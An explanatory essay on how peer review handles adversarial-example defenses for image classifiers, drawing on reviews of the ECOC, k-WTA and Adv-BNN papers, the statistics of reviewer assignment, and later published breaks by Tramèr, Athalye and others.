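Reviewer 1 had therefore been right to distrust the use of BPDA. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that BPDA isn't a general-purpose tool and works only when the loss function is already almost differentiable. But the experiment that Reviewer 1 asked for might not have exposed the problem. An exact gradient for L₃ and L₄ would have helped little if L₁ outweighed them, and the sign would still have been missing. The successful attack is closer to the one Reviewer 2 asked about. It uses the detector only to learn which test an image passes, and keeps adjusting the image until it passes both.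 Reviewer 2 had described this approach in a single sentence and asked the authors what prevented it, but nothing did.

### New results that nobody checked

Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, changed how a model represents its answer. An ordinary classifier has one output for each label and picks the label with the largest output, so an attacker may need to shift only one or two outputs. Verma and Swami instead gave each label a codeword, a row of plus and minus ones, chosen so that any two codewords differ in half their places. The model picks the label whose codeword best matches its outputs. In their strongest models, several separate networks each produce some of these outputs.

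Suppose the codewords have 16 places and the networks reproduce the right one perfectly. Each codeword is scored by multiplying it by the outputs, place by place, and adding up the results. The right codeword scores 16 and every other codeword scores 0. Flipping three outputs lowers the right codeword's score to 10 and can't raise any other score above 6, so the label doesn't change, and at least four flips are needed to produce a tie.

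That protects the model only if flipping four outputs is harder than flipping one. Write z for the outputs before the final conversion, and J for the matrix that describes how sensitive they are to the pixels. Then a small change δx to the image changes the outputs by an amount δz whose size is, approximately, limited by

‖δz‖ ≤ ‖J‖ · ‖δx‖

If the code forces the attacker to make δz twice as large and ‖J‖ stays the same, this limit means the change to the image must double too. If ‖J‖ also doubles, the gain disappears. Verma and Swami reported that ‖J‖ was comparable with and without codes.

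In the comments that NeurIPS published, Reviewer 2 doubted that the code did anything. The reviewer considered the code in one of the paper's examples equivalent to repetition, in which a model gives the same answer several times. Repeating an answer moves two labels further apart, but it also makes the last layer amplify any disturbance, and the two effects should cancel. The reviewer added that adversarial examples exist even when there are only two labels, and that there are no interesting codes for two labels. These theoretical objections cast doubt on the reported robustness without mentioning attacks. Reviewer 2 also recognised the paper's main theorem as a variant of a known result, Plotkin's bound.

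Reviewers 1 and 3 were more enthusiastic and asked for experiments. Reviewer 1 wanted the authors to confirm that their white-box attacker could see the whole model, including every network and the code. Nobody had asked this question about the threat model for AmI. Reviewer 1 also suggested a larger budget and a test on CIFAR-10, since the submission seems to have concentrated on simpler images. Reviewer 3 also wanted a test on CIFAR-10, as well as an attack stronger than PGD. The reviewer suggested trying at least the latest attack on a public leaderboard for a model that Madry and colleagues had built by adversarial training.

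For the rebuttal, the authors tested CIFAR-10 models and added the Distributionally Adversarial Attack (DAA), as requested. DAA was at or near the top of the leaderboard. Reviewer 3 noted that the paper's method reached 55% under this attack, against 44% for Madry's model, and called it a "really big improvement". Reviewer 1 found the new experiments convincing and raised their score to 8. Reviewer 3 also raised their score, and Reviewer 2 added nothing. In the meta-review that NeurIPS published, the area chair praised the "very promising results especially in the rebuttal for CIFAR10". The area chair asked for only one correction, crediting Plotkin, which the final paper does. The meta-review does not mention Reviewer 2's doubt about whether the code could help at all.

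Tramèr and colleagues found that the attacks had been using bad gradients. The model passes each network's output through a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. To compute the loss, the code then takes a logarithm, applies a second squeezing function and takes another logarithm. These operations are mathematically valid, but rounding on a computer can lose information. For example, the sigmoid turns a score of 20 into 0.999999998, which single-precision arithmetic stores as exactly 1. A score of 21 also becomes 1, so the computed gradient is zero even though the score still depends on the image. Tramèr and colleagues called the arrangement exceptionally unstable and suspected that it caused the gradient masking.

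They removed the sigmoid and the logarithm that followed it, and replaced the standard loss with one that compares the labels' scores directly. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 20%. Then they targeted each of the nine wrong labels from five random starting points, for up to 45 runs per image, and counted the attack as successful if any step fooled the model. This brought accuracy below 5%.

| Test on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 | 32-place code | Madry's model |
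|---|---|---|
| No attack (Verma and Swami) | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| PGD (Verma and Swami) | 57.4% | 47.0% |
| DAA (Verma and Swami) | 53.9% | 44.7% |
| PGD on the scores (Tramèr and colleagues) | below 20% | not reported |
| The same, with nine targets and five starts each | below 5% | not reported |

If DAA follows the same faulty gradient as PGD, its failure against the new defense adds no evidence of robustness. The leaderboard ranked attacks by how well they worked against Madry's model, which didn't have these operations at the end. The rebuttal understandably reassured people, because DAA did slightly better than PGD against both models, as a stronger attack should, and the new defense kept its lead. The authors could have reported the result in good faith.

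The published paper contains warning signs. On MNIST, a 16-place version of the defense scores 100% under two attacks, which means neither attack succeeded on any image tested. The same version scores 99.48% with no attack. These scores can be consistent, since researchers often run slow attacks on a small sample. If the sample had 100 images, a model with 99.48% accuracy would get all of them right about 59% of the time.

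Another sign, in Verma and Swami's plot of MNIST accuracy against the size of the budget, is harder to excuse. They knew the grey-image argument and used it to explain why accuracy drops sharply around 0.5. They took the drop as "crucial evidence" that their defense didn't rely on gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same curve, because accuracy is still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. The plot uses 200 test images, so 40% means about 80 correct answers. Turning every image grey would leave at most about 23 correct answers in a typical sample of that size. No reviewer mentions the plot, and Verma and Swami may have added it after the reviews.

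Verma and Swami also argued that their defense was unlikely to mask gradients because it consisted of standard parts. The parts were standard, but the order in which the code applied them caused the problem. A reviewer could have discovered this by reading the last few lines of the model's code, or by asking Verma and Swami to attack the scores before the sigmoid. That attack would have taken them less work than the CIFAR-10 experiments, but only someone who already suspected the final layers would have thought to ask for it.

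## Why many defenses get no reviewer who can attack them

Carlini (2020) estimated in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that the most recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences had each received between fifty and a hundred defense papers. He wrote this in February 2020, after he and three colleagues had broken thirteen accepted defenses. He thought there were too few qualified reviewers for that many papers, so a few defenses would get in by luck because "no one was there to strike them down". He had spent years breaking such papers, so his guess is informed, but he doesn't say how he arrived at the range.

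Authors who break their own defense have only a negative result, which Carlini says people don't accept for publication. Much of the checking is then left to reviewers, who can't be expected to build an attack. Carlini and his colleagues, a team of four, needed two months for the thirteen defenses they studied, or four to five days per defense. A reviewer with three weeks and several papers can at most read an evaluation and recognise that its attack is weak.

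### How many papers would have no expert

Suppose that a share q of the reviewers who might receive a defense can judge an attack, and that each paper gets n reviewers, chosen independently. The chance that none of them can judge it is

(1 − q)ⁿ

Carlini gives no figure for q, so the values used here are assumptions. If q is 0.3 and a paper has three reviewers, the chance that none of them can judge the attack is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. At a conference with 75 defenses, the middle of Carlini's range, this would happen to about 26 of them. With 50 defenses it would be about 17, and with 100 about 34.

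| Reviewers who can judge an attack | Papers out of 75 if q = 0.3 | Papers out of 75 if q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 26 | 5 |
| One | 33 | 22 |
| Two | 14 | 32 |
| All three | 2 | 16 |

The expected number of uncovered papers would fall below one only if q exceeded 0.76. Adding reviewers lowers that number, but slowly. At q = 0.3, a fourth reviewer for every paper reduces it from 26 to 18.

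At q = 0.3, the most common situation, shown in the table's second row, is a single expert alongside two reviewers who can't judge the attack. An area chair can side with one reviewer against two, so a lone expert who names a specific flaw may well prevail. But a reviewer with only a general doubt can easily lose, as Reviewer 2 of *Error Correcting Output Codes* did when the other two raised their scores.

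Real conferences don't choose reviewers independently. In the example, 75 papers need 225 reviews, and experts write about 68 of them. If the organisers gave every paper its first expert before giving any paper a second, only about 7 papers would have none. If experts were always assigned three to a paper, about 52 papers would have none. Clustering seems more likely than an even spread, because a defense that resembles well-known work will attract several specialists while an unusual one attracts none.

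ICLR's reviewer pool as a whole has kept up with submissions. The conference received 2,594 papers in 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Crawl and Visualize ICLR 2020 OpenReview Data*, and Synced (2019) reported about 2,200 reviewers. For 2026, ICLR reports 19,525 valid submissions and 18,054 reviewers. Submissions grew to about 7.5 times their 2020 level, and the reviewer pool to about 8.2 times. These figures don't show whether the number of reviewers with attack expertise grew at a similar rate.

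ICLR gives no breakdown by topic, so its figures can't replace Carlini's estimate of fifty to a hundred defenses. That many would have been 2% to 4% of the ICLR 2020 submissions, and the same share in 2026 would be roughly 380 to 750 papers. With four reviewers each and q still at 0.3, between 90 and 180 of those papers would have no expert reviewer. The share may have changed a great deal since 2020, so this only shows how the problem grows with the conference if nothing else changes.

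A paper can also get fewer independent opinions than reviews. If two reviewers give it to the same language model, their reviews may amount to one opinion. In 2026, ICLR ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had classified as written entirely by a language model, but it doesn't say how many there were. A lone expert also needs a discussion to persuade the other reviewers, and ICLR cut the discussion short that year after a data leak.

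### Matching reviewers by topic

No organiser can read thousands of papers and choose reviewers by hand, so conferences use software. *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem* (Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. An algorithm compares the text of each submission with each reviewer's past papers and produces a similarity score. Reviewers then look through abstracts and bid on papers they want to review, and the organisers adjust the scores to reflect the bids. A second algorithm assigns reviewers to papers, often by maximising the total score.

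The older text-matching methods compare how often words occur, and give rare words more weight than common ones. A made-up example with only three terms shows what this rewards. Let the weights for "defense", "training" and "attack" be (3, 2, 1) in a submission, (3, 3, 0) in the papers of a reviewer who builds defenses, and (1, 0, 3) in the papers of one who breaks them. A standard measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such lists:

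cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The builder scores 0.94 and the breaker 0.51, so the builder gets the paper to review. The gap would usually be smaller in practice, because papers that break defenses discuss those defenses at length. But the calculation doesn't distinguish someone who can design an adaptive attack from someone who has only written about robustness.

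OpenReview's own test also rewards these algorithms for recognising authors. It removes a paper from the collection and checks whether the algorithm ranks that paper's author among the paper's best reviewers. Stelmakh and colleagues object that an algorithm can be good at recognising authors and still be poor at judging who could review other people's work. The objection is serious for defenses because the people who most resemble a defense's authors also build defenses, and may have learned to evaluate them in the same way.

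To test the scores, Stelmakh and colleagues asked 58 researchers to name papers they had read in the past year and rate their own expertise in reviewing each one from 1 to 5, which produced 477 ratings. The team then gave each algorithm pairs of papers and checked whether it picked the one the researcher was better qualified to review. The algorithms were wrong 12% to 30% of the time when the researcher's expertise in the two papers differed widely. When the researcher had high expertise in both, they were wrong 36% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

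These error rates may be somewhat higher than in ordinary use, because the survey encouraged participants to include papers that would be tricky for software. About 40% of the participants came from Carnegie Mellon University. For defenses, a high expertise rating also doesn't guarantee that the reviewer can judge the attack. A researcher who has read fifty papers on robustness but never attacked a model might honestly choose 5, and an algorithm that predicted this rating perfectly could still send them the paper.

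Bids could correct the match if people who break defenses bid on them. But a bid reflects willingness as well as expertise, and reviewers bid after glancing at the abstract, which rarely shows how the authors tested their defense. The bar for joining the reviewer pool is also low. Stelmakh and colleagues note that in many areas of machine learning, two published papers are usually enough to review for a leading conference.

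Maximising the sum of the scores can also leave some papers with a poorly matched reviewer. Suppose reviewer A scores 0.9 on one paper and 0.5 on another, while reviewer B scores 0.5 and 0.2. Giving A the first paper and B the second adds up to 1.1, while the reverse adds up to 1.0. The software therefore leaves the second paper with a reviewer who scores 0.2, although both papers could have had one who scores 0.5. Researchers have designed fairer rules that protect the worst-matched papers, but these rules rely on topic scores, so they don't ensure that attack expertise is distributed fairly.

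*MERIT* (2026) proposes matching reviewers to papers by separate kinds of expertise. It notes that several existing methods measure the overall overlap between a paper and a reviewer, but don't identify which expertise the paper most needs. MERIT uses a language model to compare papers and reviewers on a list of criteria, weighted by importance. For a defense paper, the criteria could include experience designing adaptive attacks. This would help only if that experience were on the list and the reviewer's publications showed it, and it wouldn't increase the number of experts.

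Reviewers also describe their own expertise on the review form, but again mostly by topic. ICML's form lets reviewers say that they have published in the submission's "narrow area". ICLR 2020 offered four levels, from not knowing much about the area to having published in it for several years. Rieck found in *A short analysis of ICLR 2020 reviews* that reviewers at the lowest level gave the top score, "accept", in 10.0% of their reviews, compared with 6.8% for those at the highest level. The least experienced reviewers also wrote shorter reviews, averaging 314 words compared with 425.

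This fits the idea that people who know a field find more to object to, but Rieck covers the whole conference and doesn't check which reviewers were right. The two groups may also have reviewed different papers. A reviewer at the highest level for a defense paper could be someone who has spent years publishing defenses that nobody has tested properly.

### Why agreement between reviewers doesn't help much

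NeurIPS has twice measured how much a decision depends on which reviewers a paper gets. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the 2014 programme chairs, ran the first experiment. They formed two separate committees and sent about 170 of the 1,678 submissions to both, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They divided the reviewers at random but split the area chairs by hand so that both committees covered the necessary subjects.

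Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report a larger version from 2021 in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They duplicated a random 10% of submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers and area chair. The committees didn't know about the experiment, but the submitting authors did and were told to answer each set of reviews separately.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
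| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The second and last rows describe the same decisions, although the last looks much worse. In 2021, the two committees made 401 acceptances in total. Both accepted 99 papers, which account for 198 of those acceptances, and the other 203 went to papers that only one committee accepted. Most of their agreement was on which papers to reject. Many of the disputed papers were close calls, and disagreement falls to 16.0% if small differences between neighbouring categories don't count.

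The committees agreed even less on which papers to highlight. One picked 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or spotlight and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The spotlight for *Attacks Meet Interpretability* was therefore weak evidence that its evaluation was sound. Unanimity doesn't guarantee soundness either, since the two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each was unanimous.

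Some of the disagreement came from flaws that one committee found and the other missed. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention incorrect proofs, methodological flaws and closely related earlier work. The organisers accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a "fatal flaw", meaning an error in a major result that the authors couldn't easily fix. They rejected four papers for this reason. The committee that missed the flaw in one of them had chosen that paper as a spotlight.

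Afterwards the organisers showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews. The chairs stood by their own decision in 45% of the responses, called the paper borderline in 48%, and thought the other committee had been right in only 7%. The organisers received responses for fewer than half of the disputed papers, and the chairs who answered may have been the more careful ones. Still, the figures give little reason to think that a single dissenting expert will usually change minds.

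These experiments measured whether committees agree, but two committees can agree on a mistake. At q = 0.3, the chance that two independent committees of three both lack an expert is 0.343 × 0.343, or about 12%, which is about 9 of 75 defenses. If both committees accepted a broken defense because its robust accuracy looked high, that would count as a consistent decision. A better test of whether reviewers catch flaws would be to plant a known one in a defense paper, such as a badly chosen step size, and count how many reviewers noticed it. The NeurIPS experiments used ordinary submissions, with no list of known errors to compare the reviews against.

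Reviewers differ in which errors they find, and this is the result that best applies to defense papers. A second committee sometimes catches what the first missed, so the choice of reviewers matters. The percentages don't apply to defenses, both because they cover every subject at the conference and because reviewers may disagree less than usual about a defense tested with a faulty attack. Those who can't judge the attack all see the same impressive table.

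### Defenses rejected on suspicion

A shortage of attack expertise can also hurt sound defenses. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that a decade of broken defenses has made reviewers too distrustful. They say a new defense must withstand future attacks as well as known ones, or at least be too complicated for a reviewer to find the flaw. Reviewers suspect that the authors tested too little even when nothing in the paper shows it. The rebuttal period is too short to run enough new experiments, so the suspicion leads to rejection, and researchers have less reason to work on defenses.

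Eykholt and colleagues give two examples, both papers that ICLR 2020 rejected. In one, Dhaliwal and Hambrook proposed Compressive Recovery Defense, which tries to reconstruct the original image from a manipulated one before the model classifies it. Eykholt and colleagues report that Reviewer 3 called the algorithm "merely a clever version of gradient masking" and thought its many discrete operations only made attacks harder to design. They don't quote the reviewer naming an attack that would work.

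In the other, Chen, Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier on adversarial examples from a second network, which was learning to attack it at the same time. Reviewer 2 told them to follow the community's evaluation guidelines and perform an adaptive evaluation. They replied that they already had, and asked how to design a stronger attack. Eykholt and colleagues, who have no connection with either team, report that nobody answered. They don't claim that either defense works.

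Reviewer 3 had some grounds for suspicion. *Compressive Recovery Defense* extends a method by Bafna and colleagues, which NeurIPS had accepted in 2018. That method assumes that a few frequencies describe most of an image, and uses this to undo attacks that change a small number of pixels by any amount. In the published reviews, one NeurIPS reviewer observed that it had withstood known attacks of this type in the authors' tests. Tramèr and colleagues later broke the method, along with twelve other defenses. Reviewer 3 couldn't have cited their paper, which came out two months after the ICLR decisions, and breaking the older defense doesn't prove that the extension fails. *Compressive Recovery Defense* appeared at another conference, the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks, in July 2020.

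ICLR rejected one paper partly because a reviewer suspected gradient masking, but the same conference gave a spotlight to k-Winners-Take-All, a defense designed to mask gradients. All three of its reviewers gave it 8, the highest score available, according to the Ecosyste.ms listing. Two papers can't establish a pattern, but this is what one would expect if the outcome depended heavily on who reviewed each paper.

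A reviewer who rejects every defense out of distrust will often be right, but will also reject every sound defense. If nine out of ten submitted defenses were flawed, 90% of the rejections would be correct, but none would help authors improve their work or show that the reviewer was mistaken.

Eykholt and colleagues also object to the threat model reviewers assume, in which a defense must withstand white-box access, because a real system could detect the attack in progress. To illustrate, they put a monitor called Blacklight in front of an adversarially trained model. The monitor stores the last 50 inputs and raises an alarm when a new input is too similar to one of them, as happens when PGD changes an image in small steps. It detected 93 of 100 PGD attacks.

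They then tested an attacker who knew about the monitor and sent unrelated images between the steps of the attack. With 35 rounds of these images between steps, 25 of 100 attacks succeeded, and with longer gaps nearly all did. Eykholt and colleagues reply that the extra images take time and money, and that the attacker has to guess how much history the monitor keeps. Under the usual threat model this defense would count as broken, since an attacker with a private copy of the model can develop the attack on that copy, without the monitor. The defense may still be useful where attackers have no copy and an alarm has consequences.

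Carlini also complains that good papers with narrower threat models don't get accepted, and that reviewers seem to want very high accuracy under every threat model. He thinks that basically any paper that claims to achieve this is wrong. Reviewers with that preference would reject accurate papers with modest claims and favour papers whose defenses are most likely to be broken.

### What a reviewer may ask for

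A reviewer shouldn't have to break a defense to recommend rejecting it, because the burden of proof lies with the authors. A reviewer who can't break the defense can still say what might be wrong with the test and which result would settle the question.

Reviewer 3's remark about discrete operations was close to such a request. These operations can block the gradient, and BPDA is the usual remedy. If Dhaliwal and Hambrook hadn't tried BPDA, the reviewer could have asked for it in one sentence. If they had, the reviewer would have needed to explain why it wasn't enough.

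The obvious worry about the defense by Chen, Jiang and colleagues is the attack used in training. Tramèr and colleagues found that when a training attack often fails to find adversarial examples, the trained model doesn't resist stronger attacks. They also found that many defenses combined with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone. A reviewer could therefore have asked the authors to run a long PGD attack from many starting points on both the new model and an ordinary adversarially trained one. The authors could do much less with the request to "perform an adaptive evaluation", particularly as they believed they had already done one.

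A reviewer can sometimes fairly reject a standard test without having a better attack ready. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes how AutoAttack can mislead people who use it on a defense with a random component. The software gives only an easily missed warning and suggests its version for randomised models. That version contains only gradient attacks, so gradient masking can defeat all of them. A reviewer who knows this can explain why a good AutoAttack score doesn't show that the defense is robust, and ask for an attack that doesn't use gradients.

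Knowing one such case doesn't prepare a reviewer for the next. Tramèr and colleagues grouped their methods under six themes, and the most common theme applied to only seven of the thirteen defenses. A specific request can also produce a misleading result, as it did with the DAA experiment for *Error Correcting Output Codes*. But because the request named an attack, other researchers could later check how meaningful the result was.

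Some reviewers will suspect that a defense is flawed but not know which test to request. They can admit this and lower their confidence score, as one reviewer of *Attacks Meet Interpretability* did, but the paper still lacks an expert reviewer. It would help more to tell the area chair what kind of expertise is missing while there is time to find it. Senior area chairs' duties at NeurIPS 2021 included helping area chairs find expert reviewers, and ICLR 2020 set aside a week for substitute and emergency reviews, according to Synced.

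## Breaks posted as public comments, and breaks that came after acceptance

Someone with attack expertise may read a defense paper even if none of its assigned reviewers has that expertise. On OpenReview, this person may be able to post a public comment on the paper's page while the reviewers are still deciding. A comment containing a working attack gives the reviewers the evidence they are least able to produce themselves. The breaks described below come from papers and short notes, so they show what such a comment could contain, but not how often attackers post one or how reviewers react.

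### Who can comment, and who has to answer

Conference organisers decide who can comment, including whether outsiders can, and commenters choose their readers from a list of options, according to *Comment Stage*, a page of OpenReview's documentation. ICLR lets anyone with an account comment until the public discussion closes, on November 11 for the 2027 conference. A commenter can write for everyone or restrict the note to the reviewers and those above them, to area chairs and those above them, or to the programme chairs alone. A restricted note avoids embarrassing the authors if the attack turns out to be wrong, but they can't point out the mistake if the note is hidden from them.

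A new account with an institutional email address works immediately. An account without one can spend up to two weeks in moderation, so an independent researcher who registers on the day the reviews appear might get access just as the discussion closes.

Outsiders could once choose whether to sign their comments, according to ICLR's *What is the “signature” field when submitting a comment/review?*, an undated help page from when reviewing was single-blind. A signature lets readers check whether the commenter has a competing defense to promote. It also exposes the commenter more than the authors, because submissions are now anonymous until the decision. A doctoral student could publicly break a paper without knowing who wrote it, and an author who saw the student's name could later assess their job application.

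The attacker also needs the model. ICLR encourages authors to upload their code, and code uploaded with the paper becomes public. But authors may instead post a link that only the reviewers and area chairs can see. An outsider then has to rebuild the defense from its description, and the authors can fairly reply that the attack broke an inaccurate copy of the defense.

ICLR's description of the public discussion doesn't require reviewers or area chairs to answer an outsider, and it doesn't specify who gets a notification. Area chairs still have a good reason to read a comment containing an attack, because ICLR wrote in a 2025 statement that they must always base their recommendation on the reviews, the authors' response, the discussion and their own assessment.

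### What an attack can change

During the discussion phase, a working attack can still affect the decision. Reviewers can question the authors about it and lower their scores. The authors can repeat the attack and upload a revised paper with a lower robust accuracy or a narrower claim, and ICLR shows what changed from the original. But reviewers and area chairs may ignore revisions that differ significantly from the submission, such as one in which the main result drops from 50% to almost zero. The authors can also withdraw the paper, but ICLR then reveals their names immediately.

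Reviewers can check a commenter's adversarial examples quickly, even if finding them took days. Suppose a commenter posts altered versions of 1,000 test images. A reviewer who has the authors' model can confirm that no pixel has moved by more than ε or left the range from 0 to 1, and then run the model on the images. If the model classifies 20 of them correctly, its robust accuracy on that sample is at most 2%, no matter how the attacker found the changes. If the defense has a random component, the reviewer would need to run the model several times. These checks don't require expertise in attacks, but they do require running code, which ICLR doesn't ask reviewers to do.

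Finishing the attack in time is harder. Tramèr and colleagues, one of the most experienced teams in the field, needed four to five days per defense, so they could test about three during the two-week discussion. That would be 3% to 6% of the defense papers if a conference receives between fifty and a hundred, as Carlini estimated. The reviewers and area chairs then confer in private for three weeks. An attacker who finishes on November 12 is one day too late for the public discussion, although ICLR won't announce its decisions until December 9.

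Once it does, the authors can no longer withdraw under ICLR's withdrawal policy. They can still prepare a final version, and ICLR plans to send instructions for it in mid-February 2027, so the authors could choose to include a break that comes out over the winter. A later note can warn readers but doesn't change the paper, and whether such a note counts as a correction is a separate question.

Attackers also have reasons to wait for the decisions. Tramèr and colleagues considered only defenses that ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS had accepted, because acceptance indicated that independent reviewers found them interesting and sound. ICLR reported accepting 27.4% of its valid submissions in 2026. If defenses are accepted at about the same rate, nearly three quarters of the submissions an attacker picked at random would be rejected. Attacks on those papers would still be useful, since authors often submit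 rejected papers elsewhere, but fewer people would learn from them. Attackers can also publish a study of several accepted defenses as a paper, which they can't do with a comment.

### The ICLR 2018 defenses

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 as a group. The first version, released in February 2018, already covered the accepted defenses, so the decisions must have been out by then, and the attacks came too late to inform them.

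The researchers gave the name "obfuscated gradients" to a kind of gradient masking. They distinguished three types and developed an attack technique for each, including BPDA, which first appeared in this paper.

According to the slides for Athalye and colleagues' talk, ICLR 2018 had thirteen defense papers. The study covered the nine that claimed to withstand an attacker with white-box access and didn't rely on a certificate, meaning a mathematical proof of robustness. It provides no evidence about the other four. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Under each original paper's threat model, the attacks brought six of those seven to about 0% accuracy and partially broke the other one. The first version of the study had counted seven out of eight.

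If someone had posted these attacks as seven separate comments before the decisions, each paper's reviewers could have used the one about their paper, but they would have seen only one paper with a faulty test. Athalye and colleagues described the attacks together, which showed that the defenses failed for related reasons and gave future authors and reviewers something to look for. ICML, where they presented the work later in 2018, also peer reviewed it.

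### A short comment on Adv-BNN

Other researchers have published breaks of single defenses as short papers, often with "comment" in the title. *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Brendel and Bethge, 2017) broke a defense that drives a network's units into saturation, where their outputs barely react to the input. Brendel later joined the team that broke the thirteen defenses.

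Two years after that comment, *Comment on Adv-BNN* (Zimmermann, 2019) tested a defense with a random component. *Adv-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) had combined adversarial training with a Bayesian neural network. For each weight, a number that an ordinary network learns in training and then keeps fixed, this network learns a bell curve and draws a new value from it every time it runs. It classifies an image by averaging the answers from several runs, and Zimmermann used 40.

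Liu and colleagues had taken the randomness into account in their attack. Each step of their version of PGD drew new weights and followed the resulting gradient. Zimmermann objected that a single draw can point in an unrepresentative direction. He averaged the gradient over several draws before each step:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + η · average of ∇L(xₜ, y) over the draws)

Here η is the step size. To see why this could matter, suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 1, but randomness adds an error with a standard deviation of 3. If the errors follow a bell curve, a single draw has the correct sign about 63% of the time. Averaging 40 independent draws reduces the standard deviation of the error to 3/√40, or about 0.47, and the average has the correct sign about 98% of the time. Taking many small steps can also average out some of the noise, but Zimmermann ran his attacks for 150 steps and found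 that more steps didn't help.

He tested the defense on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, under two max-norm budgets. A dash means he reported no figure. The ordinary network has no random weights to average over.

| Model | No attack | Budget 0.035, one draw per step | Budget 0.035, averaged | Budget 0.07, one draw per step | Budget 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
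| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN trained on the averaged attack | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

Under the original attack, Adv-BNN led ordinary adversarial training by 7 percentage points at the smaller budget and by about 10 at the larger one. Under the averaged attack, it fell slightly behind at both. This failure was much milder than those of the ICLR 2018 defenses, since Adv-BNN was still roughly as robust as adversarial training, but there was no longer evidence that the random weights added anything.

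Part of this result depends on a stronger baseline, because Zimmermann adjusted the settings of ordinary adversarial training until it did better than Liu and colleagues had reported. The drop from 37.6% to 30.3%, however, comes from the attack alone. Zimmermann also retrained Adv-BNN with his own attack, and this version was the most robust of the three models, though he conceded that its small lead might only reflect the choice of settings.

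The note appeared in July 2019, nine months after the defense paper. It covers one dataset because problems in the published code kept Zimmermann from testing two others. He doesn't state how many draws he averaged in the attack or how much the results vary between runs, and a reviewer might have asked for both. Still, the note would have made a good public comment, because it identifies the suspected fault and gives the formula for the repaired attack, so anyone with the model could try it.

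### k-Winners-Take-All

Two years after the ICLR 2018 study's warning about gradient masking, *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2020) presented k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), a defense that masks gradients on purpose. An ordinary network passes on every positive output of a layer, while k-WTA passes on only the k largest. Its strongest version keeps one in ten.

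Suppose a layer produces the outputs 0.51, 0.50 and 0.20, and k is 1. The next layer receives 0.51, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the second output to 0.52, the next layer receives 0, 0.52 and 0, an entirely different signal. In a large network such switches happen constantly. The gradient describes only what happens before the next switch, so it soon becomes useless to an attacker. In their abstract, Xiao and colleagues reported that k-WTA networks were more robust than traditional ones under white-box attacks in every case they tested.

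Tramèr and colleagues chose the defense because, if it had worked, it would have contradicted the prevailing view that gradient masking is a fundamental flaw. They found several weaknesses in the evaluation before attacking the defense themselves. The paper's attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps and were not repeated from new starting points, although repeating them can often lower accuracy by 10% or more. The paper had no plot of accuracy against perturbation budget. Two of its attacks minimise Euclidean distance, but it measured success under a max-norm limit. These attacks should therefore have looked much weaker than those designed for that limit, but the results were often within a few percentage points of each other.

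Tramèr and colleagues were most concerned that Xiao and colleagues hadn't tried an attack that works without gradients, which is the obvious test when a defense makes gradients useless by design. Xiao and colleagues had instead used a transfer attack, in which the attacker trains a separate copy of the network, creates adversarial examples for the copy and hopes that they also fool the original. They considered this the strongest attack available without access to the model's internals. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because two networks with the same design can end up very different if they start training from different random values. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less. Xiao and colleagues claimed 50.0% for their adversarially trained network and 13.1% for the one without adversarial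 training, both on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

Someone could have raised all of these points in a public comment without running any experiments, but showing that the defense failed required attacking it.

The critics first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down without rising reliably, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the loss as they moved an image in a random direction, altering it by at most 0.1%. The loss stayed almost level, jumped, and stayed level again.

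A one-pixel example shows how such a shape can mislead an attacker. Let the loss be

L(x) = 0.02 · ⌊100x⌋ − x

where ⌊100x⌋ is 100x rounded down to a whole number. At x = 0.505 the loss is 0.495. Between jumps it slopes downwards, so the gradient is −1 and tells the attacker to darken the pixel. With a budget of 0.03, this leads to x = 0.475, where the loss has fallen to 0.465. Brightening the pixel to 0.535 would have raised it to 0.525. An attacker who ignores the gradient and compares the losses at the two ends gets (0.525 − 0.465) / 0.06, or +1, and moves in the right direction.

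An image has thousands of pixels, so the attacker makes this comparison along random directions. In its general form, the estimate is

g(x) ≈ average of δ · (L(x + δ) − L(x − δ)) / 2σ²

where δ is a random change to the whole image and σ is its standard deviation. Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 random changes with a standard deviation of 8/255 and repeated the attack for 100 steps. If each step used new changes, that comes to two million evaluations per image.

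The critics describe their attack as querying the model and using differences in the loss, but their printed formula averages the gradients at the nearby points. In the one-pixel example, the gradient is −1 almost everywhere, so averaging it would still give the wrong direction. A real network's gradients vary more, and averaging might help there. The critics released their code, so readers can check which version produced the results.

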